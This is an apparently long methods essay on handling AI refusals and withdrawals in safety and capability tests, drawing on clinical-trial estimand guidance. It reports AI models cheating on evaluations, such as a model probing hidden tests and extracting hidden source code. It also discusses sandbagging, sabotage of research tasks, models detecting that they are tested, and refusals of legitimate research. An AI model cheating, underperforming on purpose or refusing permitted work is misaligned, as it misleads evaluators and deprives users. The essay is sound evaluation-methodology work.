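A treatment policy strategy is simple only if researchers can keep measuring after a withdrawal. A patient who has stopped taking a drug can still come in for a blood test, but ICH notes that the strategy fails for death, because no later measurement is possible. An ordinary refused run has a similar problem, since it leaves little or nothing to measure afterward. The UK AI Security Institute's testers partly avoided this by sending reminders and rewinding conversations, but the reminders then became part of what they were testing.

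The while-on-treatment strategy needs the most care in AI testing. If the first chance to sabotage a 40-step research task comes at step 30, a system's good behavior before exiting at step 2 is no evidence about sabotage. ICH recommends reporting how long patients stayed on treatment alongside this kind of result. Hernán and colleagues go further and argue that "while on treatment" isn't an estimand at all, because it specifies which data to use but not what question to answer. They seem to be right about a test like this one. The strategy is easier to defend for an agent that works for hours with regular opportunities to misbehave, because a rate of misbehavior per hour is then meaningful.

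Testers can use different strategies for different kinds of withdrawal. They might count open refusals as part of the outcome but, for runs that an outside filter blocked, ask what would have happened without the block. They would need to tell the two apart, so the choice of strategy determines what they have to record.

### Runs that would finish under either condition

Principal strata, the least intuitive part of the guideline, matter when a test compares two conditions and the system withdraws from different runs in each.

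Suppose testers want to know whether a system commits less sabotage when a notice says that someone is monitoring its work. They start each of 200 scenarios twice, once with the notice and once without it. The system might finish a scenario under both conditions, only with the notice, only without it, or under neither. These four possibilities divide the scenarios into groups called principal strata. The testers can compare the system's conduct with and without the notice only in the scenarios it would finish under both conditions, because it would withdraw from at least one run of each of the others.

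Comparing all the finished runs in one condition with all those in the other can give the wrong answer. Suppose the system dislikes 50 of 200 scenarios and sabotages 10 of those 50 whenever it goes ahead with them. It sabotages 6 of the other 150. Without the notice it finishes everything, so the sabotage rate is 16 out of 200, or 8%. With the notice it refuses the 50 it dislikes, so the rate among finished runs is 6 out of 150, or 4%. The drop comes entirely from the refusals, because the rate in the 150 scenarios it finishes either way is 4% with or without the notice. The notice turned some sabotage into refusals, which may be worth having, but it did not make the system more honest in the work it accepted.

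In a trial, nobody can see which stratum a patient belongs to, because each patient normally gets only one of the treatments. Researchers have to infer the stratum from other characteristics, which ICH warns usually requires strong assumptions. Hernán and colleagues conclude that the resulting estimates are of no direct use to decision-makers, who can't identify the patients the estimates apply to.

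AI testers are in a better position because they can start the same scenario under both conditions. But a scenario that the system finished once in each condition might end in a refusal next time, so the testers need repeated runs to estimate how reliably the system finishes it. Even a perfect comparison within this stratum would leave out every scenario the system would refuse, and those are the scenarios that raised the suspicion of attrition bias.

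### Choosing a strategy for each kind of test

In a safeguard test, refusal is the outcome, as death is in a trial that measures survival, so there is no intercurrent event. The tester still has to define the treatment as either the whole product or the model alone. If a provider's filter blocks a request before the model sees it, a test of the product should count the block as a success, but a test of the model loses an observation, because nobody knows whether the model would have refused unaided.

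A capability test calls for a hypothetical strategy because it is meant to measure what the system could do if it did not refuse. ICH is wary of such strategies and wants researchers to describe and justify the imagined circumstances. It accepts that regulators may want to know how patients would have fared without access to a rescue drug. It is much more doubtful about asking how patients who stopped because of side effects would have fared if they had continued, since it is unclear what would have made them continue.

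For dangerous capabilities the hypothetical is easy to justify, because people with bad intentions may well find ways round a refusal, but the tester still needs to specify it. "Had it not refused" could mean that a user reworded the request, that someone retrained the model to comply, or that the developer supplied a version without the usual restrictions. A model might perform differently in each case. For instance, retraining could damage its abilities, and a disguised request could leave out information it needed. The tester should choose the circumstance that worries the people relying on the test. A company keeping its model on its own servers might worry mainly about rewording, while one releasing its model for public download has to consider retraining.

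How a refusal should count in a propensity test depends on whether the system will also be able to refuse in deployment, and on what its users will do when it refuses.

Suppose the scenarios in the invented test are a fair sample of the work a company plans to hand over, and the deployed system can refuse a task, which then goes to a human. In that case, 3% is a reasonable figure for the share of tasks handed to the system that end in misbehaviour. Refused tasks produce none, so what the system might have done with them doesn't matter for this question. The company should still want to know that the system will refuse 40% of its tasks.

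The 43% is also useful, provided nobody calls it a misbehaviour rate. It is a composite outcome, the share of tasks for which the company doesn't get finished, honest work, and it would interest a manager deciding whether the system can replace a team of research assistants. It is a poor measure of danger because it gives an apology the same weight as an act of sabotage. ICH has a similar concern about composite outcomes in clinical trials and suggests that a death might need a different score from stopping treatment because of a side effect.

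The 5% is harder to defend. It describes the finished runs accurately, but a reader will probably take it as the rate to expect if the system finished every run. Hernán and colleagues describe the same confusion in medicine. Researchers who want the effect of a treatment *if everybody had adhered* to the protocol often calculate the effect *among those who adhered*, who are a self-selected part of the group.

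The difference matters in practice if the company plans to resubmit each refused task until the system accepts it. Suppose the 200 runs used 200 different tasks, and that the system always finishes 100 of them and misbehaves in 1. It finishes each of the other 100 only a fifth of the time, so it completes 20 of them in the test and misbehaves in 5. That adds up to 120 finished runs and 6 cases of misbehaviour, as in the invented test. If the company resubmits the 80 refused tasks until the system has done them all, and a later attempt is as risky as an early one, the system will misbehave in about 25 of the second 100 tasks. That makes 26 out of 200, or 13%. A tester who knew about the resubmissions could have set out to estimate that figure, either by letting refused sessions continue or by planning the necessary repeats.

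### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 measurement shows how much the treatment of an intercurrent event can matter in a real evaluation. The event was cheating rather than refusal, but evaluators still had to decide how to handle runs that had not gone as intended.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, a measure of ability based on how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do most of the tasks first, and METR records how long they take. The AI system then makes six independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that relates task length to the system's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

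GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, some of its intermediate submissions contained code to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR looks for such behaviour with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs. METR then calculated the result in three ways.

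| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, whereas METR (2026) describes its usual error bars as roughly a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat wider for recent models. The rule also affected how the model compared with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

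Counting cheating as failure, the standard rule, is a composite strategy, in which a run succeeds only if the system solves the task within the rules. Counting it as success ignores the event, as a treatment policy strategy does, and measures whether the system gets a passing score by any means. Many readers probably wanted to know how the model would have done if cheating had been impossible, which neither rule measures. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting it as success gives too high a figure, because the model would surely have failed some.

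Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. These tasks matter because the curve crosses 50% where the system starts to fail, and a strong model rarely fails short tasks. There were few long tasks to begin with. METR (2026) had only 31 lasting eight hours or more after enlarging its collection in January, up from 14. Without some of the useful ones, METR had to extend the curve from tasks the model mostly passed, and the remaining data could barely rule out a horizon of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

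This is a severe form of the problem with completers-only results, because the runs that would have settled the question are missing. A tester who discards refusals can have the same problem, as with the training requests that Opus 4.8 always declined.

METR's testers could read the cheating runs and see what the model had done, so they could score them in more than one way. Refusals are harder to score this way because a refused run often contains only a sentence or two.

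METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably sensible, but it means the time-horizon test itself contributed little to the decision. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR released an updated measurement in November with tasks that would take people far longer. With more long tasks, losing a few should matter less, unless models cheat on the new ones just as often.

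### Does choosing a strategy just mean choosing the answer?

A sceptic could conclude from the figures of 3%, 5% and 43% that estimands let people choose the result they want and still look rigorous. A developer who wants to release the system will find good reasons to count withdrawals as harmless, a critic will find equally good reasons to count them as failures, and both can cite the same international guideline.

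This objection is correct about a choice made after the results are in. For that reason, ICH tells researchers to define the estimand before designing the trial and to include it in the protocol. If they change it partway through, they should normally amend the protocol, and ICH warns that the change may damage the trial's credibility. The final report has to show which analyses the researchers planned in advance and how often each intercurrent event occurred. Because METR had a standard rule for cheating, readers could see that 11.3 hours was the figure it would have reported for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual method and that the other two figures departed from that method.

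Writing the rule down early isn't enough, however, because a developer may know from previous models that its system refuses a lot and choose the flattering rule months ahead. Requiring the rule to fit the decision that the test will inform is better protection. If the company intends to resubmit refused tasks, 3% is the wrong figure even if the rule was chosen early, and an outsider can point this out without seeing any results. In drug development, the regulator can raise this problem because ICH expects it to discuss the estimand with the company before the trial begins. An AI developer running its own tests may have nobody in that role, so it would help to publish the system's intended use along with the rule.

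Another response to the objection is to calculate the result under many rules and see whether it changes. The cultural-values benchmark *GYROval* does this with 48 combinations of choices about refusals, duplicate questions and scoring, and names one combination as its primary analysis. The approach works well when all the versions are meant to answer the same question, and ICH reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for that case. The 3% and the 43% answer different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty about either, and averaging them would be meaningless.

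Even a well-chosen estimand may be impossible to estimate from the test. The company that resubmits refused tasks wants a rate for all 200, which it can't estimate from the 120 finished runs alone. ICH accepts that researchers may have to use an estimand they can estimate reliably instead, but it recommends that they also present the more relevant one and discuss its limitations. In the invented test, the fallback figure would be 3%, with a warning that it doesn't apply to a system made to do every task.

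## Recognising and recording withdrawals

Researchers have to find withdrawals in the records before they can apply a rule for counting them. Explicit refusals are easy to find, but systems also leave tasks undone without saying so, and a filter or server crash can end a run before the system has decided anything.

### A working classification

The table sorts the ways a run can fail to show the behaviour under test.

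| What happened | What the transcript shows | Can it pass unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The system states that it won't do the task, usually early on | Rarely |
| Partial compliance | Some real work, with the rest left out or replaced by something milder | Often, because there is work to grade |
| Early exit | The record stops after a few steps, perhaps with no explanation | Sometimes, because it can look like a crash |
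| Task marked done but not attempted | A completion signal with no work before it | Often, if a program only counts the signals |
| Block by the provider's filter | A stock message or status code where a reply should be | Rarely, but it can look like the model's own refusal |
| Technical failure | A timeout, an error message or a missing file | Rarely, but a grader may score it as a failed attempt |
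| Deliberate underperformance | A full-length attempt with a poor result | Nearly always |

Open refusals, partial compliance, early exits and tasks falsely marked done count as withdrawals if they prevent the tester from observing the behaviour being tested. A technical failure is not a withdrawal, and a block by a filter counts as one only if the tester has defined the system to include that filter.

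Testers can identify filter blocks fairly reliably if they know what to look for. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks. They adapted 61 "routine" tasks from published research and invented 46 that hid a hazard, for instance in an attached protein sequence. To find the blocks, they searched the transcripts for stock sentences from OpenAI's and xAI's filters and for a status code from Anthropic's. OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4%. A single refusal rate of 44% would give a poor idea of how the model behaves.

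Early exits and false completions are easier to find if the tester checks how much the system did before the run ended. In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage test, Souly and colleagues used a model grader to judge whether the system had attempted the task before it signalled that it was done. Run length is a cruder clue. In RoboHarm, a September 2026 test by the robotics benchmarking company Robocurve, AI systems controlled a pair of robot arms and received dangerous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused the doll task after a single call to the model, in a median of 23 seconds. When GPT-6 Astra went ahead with the same task, it made a median of 15 calls over 107 seconds. A tester could sort the runs by length and read the shortest first.

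Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is much harder to detect because the transcript shows an apparent attempt. In a test for sabotage, deliberately poor work is the misbehaviour the tester wants to find. In a capability test, it hides what the system can do, as a refusal would, but the tester records the run as a genuine failure.

Performance on harmless tasks can help to distinguish withdrawal from lack of ability. A third system in RoboHarm, MolmoAct2 from the research institute Ai2, completed only 6 of its 100 dangerous tasks. It had also completed none of 100 trials in Robocurve's earlier test with stationery, so Robocurve attributed the low score to lack of ability. If a system handles stationery well but fumbles with bleach, the tester has reason to suspect withdrawal, although the tasks may differ in difficulty.

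### How the coding rule changes the refusal rate

Testers who have read every transcript still have to decide which responses to call refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models 141 protein-design questions, five times each. Panels of other AI models then sorted the responses into five classes, from which the researchers calculated three refusal rates.

| Class of response | Share of responses | Included in 30.2% | Included in 31.5% | Included in 47.3% |
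|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 29.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a narrower question | 1.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-responsive, such as off-topic or cut off | 1.3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partial compliance | 15.8% | No | No | Yes |
| Full compliance | 52.8% | No | No | No |

Partial compliance accounts for most of the gap, which is much wider for some models than for others. On the questions with the highest biological risk, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the time under the strict definition but fully complied only 16% of the time. Most of the remaining responses were partial answers with warnings or omissions. Claude Opus 4.7 directly refused all of these questions, so the definition made no difference to its result.

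The definition can also change within a single paper. The methods section of *RefusalBench* defines the headline rate as direct refusals plus non-responsive answers, while the results section uses direct plus indirect refusals. The two definitions give similar rates over the whole data set (30.4% and 30.2%), but for GPT-5.4 Mini on the highest-risk questions, the first gives 31% and the second 42%.

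The strict and lenient definitions give almost the same ranking of which models look most prone to refuse, with a rank correlation of 0.997. That is an argument for a looser approach, but attrition bias depends on how many runs are missing, which a tester can't calculate from the ranking alone.

For a propensity test, we'd suggest counting partial compliance as a withdrawal only if the system stopped before it had a chance to misbehave.

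A second problem is whether to count only declared refusals. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked open language models short factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated level. Declining to answer a trivia question differs greatly from refusing safety research, but the coding problem is the same. A model grader read each reply and judged whether it contained an answer. A simpler rule counted an abstention only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "I abstain". The grader classified 20% of the replies from one model, RL-Zero General, as abstentions, whereas the simpler rule classified 1%.

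Under the simpler rule, a reply that discusses a question at length but never commits to an answer would count as an attempt. Such undeclared abstentions made up 7.7% of replies to the basic prompt across the 12 main models, while declared abstentions made up 12.7%. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared.

The higher count is probably closer to the truth. Moon and a separate AI model labelled 300 replies without seeing the graders' verdicts. For the 60 replies on which the model grader had disagreed with a program that used the first-sentence rule, the model grader matched the final labels in 87% of cases and the program in 10%. The comparison covered correctness as well as abstention, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the abstention counts alone.

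Phrase searches are more accurate when systems refuse in predictable language. Weidener and colleagues used one to detect refusals of a separate set of plainly harmful requests, and it agreed with their panel of AI judges on 97.3% of 150 sample responses. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the search had missed. A tester who relies on a phrase search should therefore expect to undercount withdrawals, and should have someone read a sample of the runs the search marks as finished.

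The record should also include the instructions given to the models, because these can change the number of abstentions far more than the coding rule does. When Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose from 20% to 91%, even though the required chance of being right stayed at 75%.

### What to divide by

Two testers who agree on every refusal can still publish different rates if they divide by different totals. In one study, Wintermute and colleagues calculated refusal rates over all attempts, but excluded runs that ended in a block or an error from their pass rate, the share of decisions that were correct.

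The pass rate comes from a version of the test in which the agent had to judge whether a task should be accepted or refused. An answer of "refuse" here is a verdict about the task, so it isn't a withdrawal, though a keyword search might count it as one. In one set-up, the filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model wrongly answered "refuse" on another 20%. It was therefore right on at most 40% of all attempts, or 67% of the attempts in which it gave a verdict. The higher figure fairly describes the model's judgment when it wasn't blocked, but would mislead a biologist who wants to know how often the product will work.

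Runs with no usable output can lower a refusal rate in the same way. Wintermute and colleagues started 5,136 runs and scored 4,627. They counted the other 509, about 10%, as not blocked. If 100 runs include 36 refusals and 10 runs with no usable output, the refusal rate is 36% under their rule but 40% among the 90 runs that could be scored.

RoboHarm produces a similar split. Claude Fable 5.1 received five dangerous instructions 20 times each. It refused all 20 doll trials, attempted the other 80 and completed 34 of them. That is 42.5% of its attempts and 34% of all trials. RoboHarm is a safeguard test, in which refusing is the right answer, so the 34% is the better measure of how often an instruction led to the dangerous act. The 42.5% better reflects the system's skill with robot arms, and only on the four tasks it attempted.

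Counting only attempts also shrinks MolmoAct2's denominator from 100 to 71, which raises its completion rate from 6% to 8.5%. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports that MolmoAct2 has no way to refuse in language, so it would be wrong to call the other 29 trials safety refusals, whatever happened in them. The record needs a category for runs in which the system neither refused nor made a recognisable attempt.

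Tom's Hardware counts 25 trials, out of 300, that ended because a robot arm overheated. Robocurve scored 22 of those 25 as failed attempts. Removing the overheating trials raises the completion rate from 42.5% to 44.4% for Fable and from 61.9% to 64.5% for Astra.

If testers score an overheated arm as a failure, they may be blaming the system for a hardware fault. Removing the trial means assuming that the fault was unrelated to what the system was doing. That assumption may be wrong, because an arm that struggles with a task for several minutes might run hotter than one that finishes quickly. The choice makes little difference to the rates here, and Robocurve published logs and video for every trial, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate them. Testers should publish the same details for timeouts and memory errors.

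### When an evaluator rewinds the conversation

In the UK institute's sabotage test, the evaluator could rewind the conversation after a refusal or a remark about being tested, so one run may contain several branches with different outcomes.

Souly and colleagues describe three ways to count a run that has several paths. The last-branch count uses only the final path. The any-branch count records an event if it happened on at least one path. The average over branches gives the share of the run's paths on which it happened.

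Suppose a run goes like this:

| Branch | What the evaluator does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes the original request | Refuses |
| 2 | Rewinds and adds a reason for the research | Refuses |
| 3 | Rewinds and says that a manager has approved the work | Finishes the task honestly |

The last-branch count records no withdrawal, the any-branch count records one, and the average over branches is two-thirds. If all 200 runs in a test went this way, the last-branch report would show 200 finished runs and no withdrawals, even though the system had refused every original request.

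The evaluator keeps trying until something works, so the last branch is usually the one where the system agreed. Someone who sees only the figure for that branch wouldn't know that the request had changed.

The other two counts can also mislead, particularly for misbehaviour. The any-branch rate rises with the number of attempts. If a system has a 5% chance of misbehaving on each branch, independently of the others, it has a 14% chance of misbehaving at least once in three branches. A system that often refuses gets more branches, so it could look worse than an equally risky system that agrees at once. Averaging can understate misbehaviour. If a system refuses on two branches and sabotages the task on the third, its average is one-third, even though it misbehaved on the only branch where it did any work.

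Souly and colleagues used different counts for different purposes, which seems right. They counted suspected sabotage if the grader flagged any branch, and they averaged over branches to compare refusals between research topics. They used the last branch to judge how well the evaluator could find a path on which the system didn't mention being tested. They warn that the evaluator may have stopped at a branch because it missed such a remark, though they expect this effect to be minor. An evaluator could also overlook a half-finished task and stop rewinding too soon.

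We'd also count withdrawals in first branches separately. This gives the refusal rate before any rewinding, which comes closest to the rate for the scenario as the testers designed it. Testers can calculate it afterwards only if they keep every branch, including abandoned ones, and record what the evaluator changed.

### Why totals are not enough

Two versions of a system can each have a withdrawal rate of 40% but withdraw from different work. One version might refuse 80 scenarios about changing a model's values, and the next might accept all of those and refuse 80 about monitoring. The totals wouldn't show that the missing evidence now concerns a different risk.

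Weidener and colleagues' results show why it helps to keep individual outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both refused 75.0% of the time. In a trial-by-trial comparison of 703 trials, each version refused only three that the other did not, so the equal totals do reflect nearly identical behaviour. GPT-5.5, from a different company, refused less often overall than Opus 4.5, at 65.8%, but it refused 97% of the questions about writing analysis scripts, compared with just under half for Opus 4.5.

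*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) tested how well different measures detect refusals moving from some questions to others when the totals stay the same. The study used a bias questionnaire in which "unknown" is the right answer to ambiguous questions. Rath simulated the movement at a 5% rate in one small model's answers. Two measures based on totals detected a change in 10% and 13% of the simulated data sets, about as often as they would give a false alarm. Two measures that compared the answers question by question detected it in 95% and 99%.

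Comparing a model's old and new versions item by item picks up random variation as well as the effects of the update. When Rath reran unchanged models with different random seeds, between 0.3% and 27% of their refusals turned into stereotyped answers, depending on the model. Testers should therefore run the old version twice before attributing every changed refusal to an update. If those two runs differ as much as the old and new versions do, the update may have changed nothing.

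Each attempt at each scenario should have its own log entry, recording the scenario, the system version, the branch, how the run ended and at which step. Attaching the transcript lets anyone who prefers a different definition of refusal recode the runs.

### A flow table for the invented test

Reports of clinical trials usually include a flow diagram that accounts for every participant, from enrolment to the final analysis. A similar diagram can account for every run in the invented test of 200 runs. In this test, the testers used the model without an outside filter and didn't rewind any conversations.

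| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 200 |
| Lost to technical failure | 0 |
| Blocked by a provider's filter | 0 |
| Withdrawn by the system | 80 |
| — Open refusal | 46 |
| — Early exit | 12 |
| — Marked done but not attempted | 14 |
| — Partial compliance that ended before any chance to misbehave | 8 |
| Finished | 120 |
| — Misbehaviour found | 6 |
| — No misbehaviour found | 114 |

The 114 include any deliberate underperformance that the grader missed. The zeros are worth printing because without them a reader can't tell whether there were no crashes or the testers left them out without saying so.

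If a program caught the open refusals and early exits but counted the 14 false completions and 8 partly done tasks as finished, it would record 58 withdrawals instead of 80, or 29% instead of 40%. The completers-only misbehaviour rate would fall from 5% to 4.2% (6 out of 142), because 22 runs in which the system never had a chance to misbehave would count as good behaviour.

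## Letting a system withdraw without losing the evidence

Testers who know that 80 of their 200 runs ended in withdrawal can try to recover some of the missing evidence or design the next test to lose less of it. Medical researchers have long had to do both without forcing anyone to stay in a trial, because participants have the right to leave at any time.

### Stopping treatment without leaving the study

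The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), written by a panel that advised the US drug regulator, distinguishes treatment dropout from analysis dropout. Treatment dropout means that a patient stops taking the drug, and analysis dropout means that the researchers never learn the patient's outcome. The first needn't cause the second, since researchers can still measure the blood pressure of someone who has quit a blood pressure drug. Yet some sponsors stop collecting data as soon as a patient stops treatment, because they see no need for more. The report recommends that sponsors keep measuring the main outcomes unless the costs clearly outweigh the benefits.

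Consent forms can make the same distinction. The National Research Council reprints the wording from DART, an HIV trial in Africa that gave people who wanted to stop the trial drugs three options. They could keep attending follow-up visits, stop attending but let researchers consult their medical records, or refuse both.

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Retention When Subjects Withdraw from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2008), data collected before a patient withdraws stay in the study database. Researchers may ask the patient to agree to further follow-up, and need new consent if the original form didn't cover it. If the patient refuses, they may not open medical records for the study, but they can still check public records to see whether the patient is alive. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2010) has a slightly softer rule for the research it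 funds, under which investigators "may" keep and analyse the earlier data.

The FDA doesn't let patients who leave a drug trial remove the data already collected about them, because those who leave are often the ones the drug made ill, and removing their records could hide its toxicity. If removal were allowed, a dishonest sponsor could improve the trial's results by encouraging those patients to leave. An AI developer could similarly improve a system's safety results by training it to refuse the test scenarios in which it behaves badly.

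In most AI tests, the task is both the treatment and the measurement, so when a system leaves the task, testers lose the outcome data. They could still adopt graded withdrawal, letting a system decline one step and do the rest, abandon the task but answer questions about it, or stop altogether. Testers would then get data from some runs that would otherwise have produced none.

### Why new runs can't replace the missing ones

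A simpler idea is to keep starting runs until enough of them finish. In the invented test, 60% of runs finish, so a tester who wants 200 finished runs would have to start about 333. If the system behaves as before, the tester will find misbehaviour in about 10 of the 200 and report 5% again, but now the results will have no visible gap.

The replacements are runs the system was willing to finish, so they resemble the 120 finished runs rather than the 80 missing ones. The National Research Council likewise says that adding participants to a trial isn't enough to reduce the bias. Replacement also makes the problem harder to see, because a reader who learns only that 200 runs finished can't tell that 133 others didn't.

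Replacing the task with another on the same topic is somewhat better, because it preserves the mix of topics. For example, if the system withdraws from a task about changing a model's values, the tester can substitute a different task about changing a model's values. But this removes the bias only if, within each topic, the system's reasons for withdrawing are unrelated to how it would have behaved.

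### Getting more out of each withdrawal

The easiest step is to keep the whole transcript up to the exit, along with any files the system wrote. This matters most when the system has already misbehaved. If it copies a password file at step 5 and leaves at step 6, deleting the run as incomplete would delete the record of a known failure.

A clean transcript from an unfinished run is less useful. A tester who scores the run as honest assumes that the system would have stayed honest to the end. Medical statisticians call this method "last observation carried forward", and it was once common in trials of painkillers. It counts a patient who had good pain relief in week two and then dropped out as having good relief in week twelve. The National Research Council advises against making it the main analysis unless there are scientific grounds for the assumption. The assumption is especially doubtful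 in tests for sabotage, because the opportunity may come late in the run.

Testers can also ask the system why it is leaving. The National Research Council wants trial staff to find out patients' reasons, and suggests asking people in advance whether they intend to come to the next visit, which can help predict who will drop out. Reasons let a tester distinguish a system that found the task impossible from one that objected to its purpose, although the reason a system gives may not be what caused it to leave. Offering an explicit exit with a box for reasons may also lead some systems to leave when they would otherwise have stayed. A tester can measure this effect by offering the exit in a random half of the runs.

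A third option is to put the choice being measured before the point where systems usually leave. A test for sabotage, for example, could begin with some data cleaning that the system could quietly do badly. Clinical trial designers do something similar when they measure the main outcome after, say, six weeks instead of a year, and continue the longer follow-up to monitor safety. The National Research Council lists this as a way to lose fewer patients, but warns that short-term effects are sometimes a poor guide to long-term ones.

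In the invented test, this could recover at most 20 of the 80 withdrawn runs: the 12 early exits and the 8 partly finished tasks. In the other 60, the system refused openly or never attempted the work. The tester could try to recover those runs by revealing the purpose of the research only after the first chance to misbehave. But a system that doesn't yet know the purpose has no reason to sabotage the research, so its good conduct at that stage would be nearly worthless as evidence. Early measurement works better for systems that leave because a task is long or frustrating.

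### Changing the request

A sentence about the user's motive can change how often a system refuses, so a tester could pick the wording that loses the fewest runs. This works if the wording doesn't also change how the system behaves once it has started.

Results from Cassel and colleagues count against that assumption. Claude Opus 4.8 never refused to write their experiment on emotional instability, but the user's stated motive still changed what it wrote. It took some action to protect the model being studied in 51% of its versions when the user gave no motive, 59% when the user mentioned AI safety, and 98% when the user mentioned AI welfare. GPT-5.5 did so in 6% of its versions when the user gave no motive and 44% when the user mentioned AI welfare. So a tester who rewords a request to avoid refusals may get more finished runs but also change the model's behaviour in all of them.

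Assigning two wordings at random and comparing them is more informative. Suppose 120 of 200 runs finish under the original wording, with misbehaviour in 6 (5%), and 160 of 200 finish under a gentler wording, with misbehaviour in 16 (10%). If the gentler wording's only effect was that more runs finished, and the system would also have finished all of the original 120 under it, then the system misbehaved in 10 of the 40 extra runs. That is 25%, five times the rate in the others. A tester can't fully check either condition, but a misbehaviour rate that rises as more runs finish is still a good reason to distrust the original 5%.

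A larger change is to run a matched milder scenario, which keeps the task's structure but removes whatever the system objects to. This is most convincing in capability tests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, wanted to measure four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry but had no access to versions without safeguards. They used questions that draw on the relevant knowledge but are harmless enough to pass safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

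| Model | Correct answers to the harmless questions | Compliance with the dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

All four models are long out of date, but the method still works. The dangerous requests alone would have revealed little about what o1 knew, because it mostly declined them. On the harmless questions, it did as well as GPT-4o. The method assumes that a model able to answer such questions could also help with the real task, but that task may require planning and troubleshooting that a quiz doesn't cover.

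Milder scenarios provide weaker evidence in propensity tests. If a system might sabotage research because it dislikes the aim, changing the aim to one it accepts removes the motive for sabotage along with the refusal.

The milder version may also be more believable. Souly and colleagues took everyday coding tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and reran them in their simulated workplace. Most of the models did worse than chance at telling these reruns from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models still judged the sabotage scenarios more like a test, though these ran in the same simulated workplace. So if a system behaves differently in the mild and objectionable versions, it may be reacting to the topic or to a suspicion that it is being watched.

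### Testing a version that refuses less

Testers can avoid most refusals by using a version of the system that its developer has trained or configured to comply. Developers already use such versions in capability tests, under names such as "helpful-only" or "pre-mitigation" models.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that companies should test a model both before and after adding safeguards and publish both results, because either one alone can mislead. Suppose a company tests only the finished product and finds that it refuses every dangerous request. The model may lack dangerous knowledge, or it may have a great deal that one clever prompt could reveal. The company could safely let anyone download the model in the first case, but in the second it should keep the model on its own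 servers and protect the files from theft.

If a company tests only the unguarded version and finds no dangerous abilities, the product is probably safe for now, but the company won't know whether its safeguards would hold in a more capable successor.

The unguarded version helps with attrition mainly because it should produce few or no withdrawals. Bowen and colleagues define it as a model that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the product on topics where neither refuses. Testers can use the second condition to check for damage from the retraining. If the modified version does worse than the product on ordinary chemistry, the retraining has probably damaged it, and its score on dangerous chemistry will be too low.

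In practice, these versions often don't meet the definition. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without stating how often they refused. There may be no earlier version to test, because developers can train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so someone would have to build a compliant version specially. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished products, possibly because companies hadn't given them anything else.

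The more basic problem is that the modified version is a different system. This matters more for propensity tests, which measure what a model is willing to do, than for capability tests, because training a model to stop refusing mostly changes what it is willing to do with knowledge it already has. Training that removes a model's objections to a research project may also remove its motive to sabotage the project, making the modified version look safer than the original. Or it may produce a model that goes along with anything, including a hint that sabotage would be welcome, making the modified version look less safe.

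The tester can also partly check the modified version by running both versions on the scenarios that the original finishes. If the original misbehaves in 5% of them and the modified version in 20%, the modified version is a poor stand-in. If both misbehave in 5%, the tester has some reason to treat the modified version's conduct in the other scenarios as evidence about the original. The reason is limited because the comparison covers only work that neither version objects to, and the training was meant to change how the model responds to the rest.

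### Following up a random sample

Researchers can contact a random sample of the people who dropped out, ask why they left, and measure the outcomes of those who are willing. The National Research Council describes this source of evidence as very useful and rarely used.

In the invented test, the tester picks 20 of the 80 withdrawn runs at random and does whatever it takes to find out how each would have gone. That might mean explaining the research, answering the system's objections, or returning to the point just before it withdrew. Suppose the tester gets all 20 to finish and finds misbehaviour in 5.

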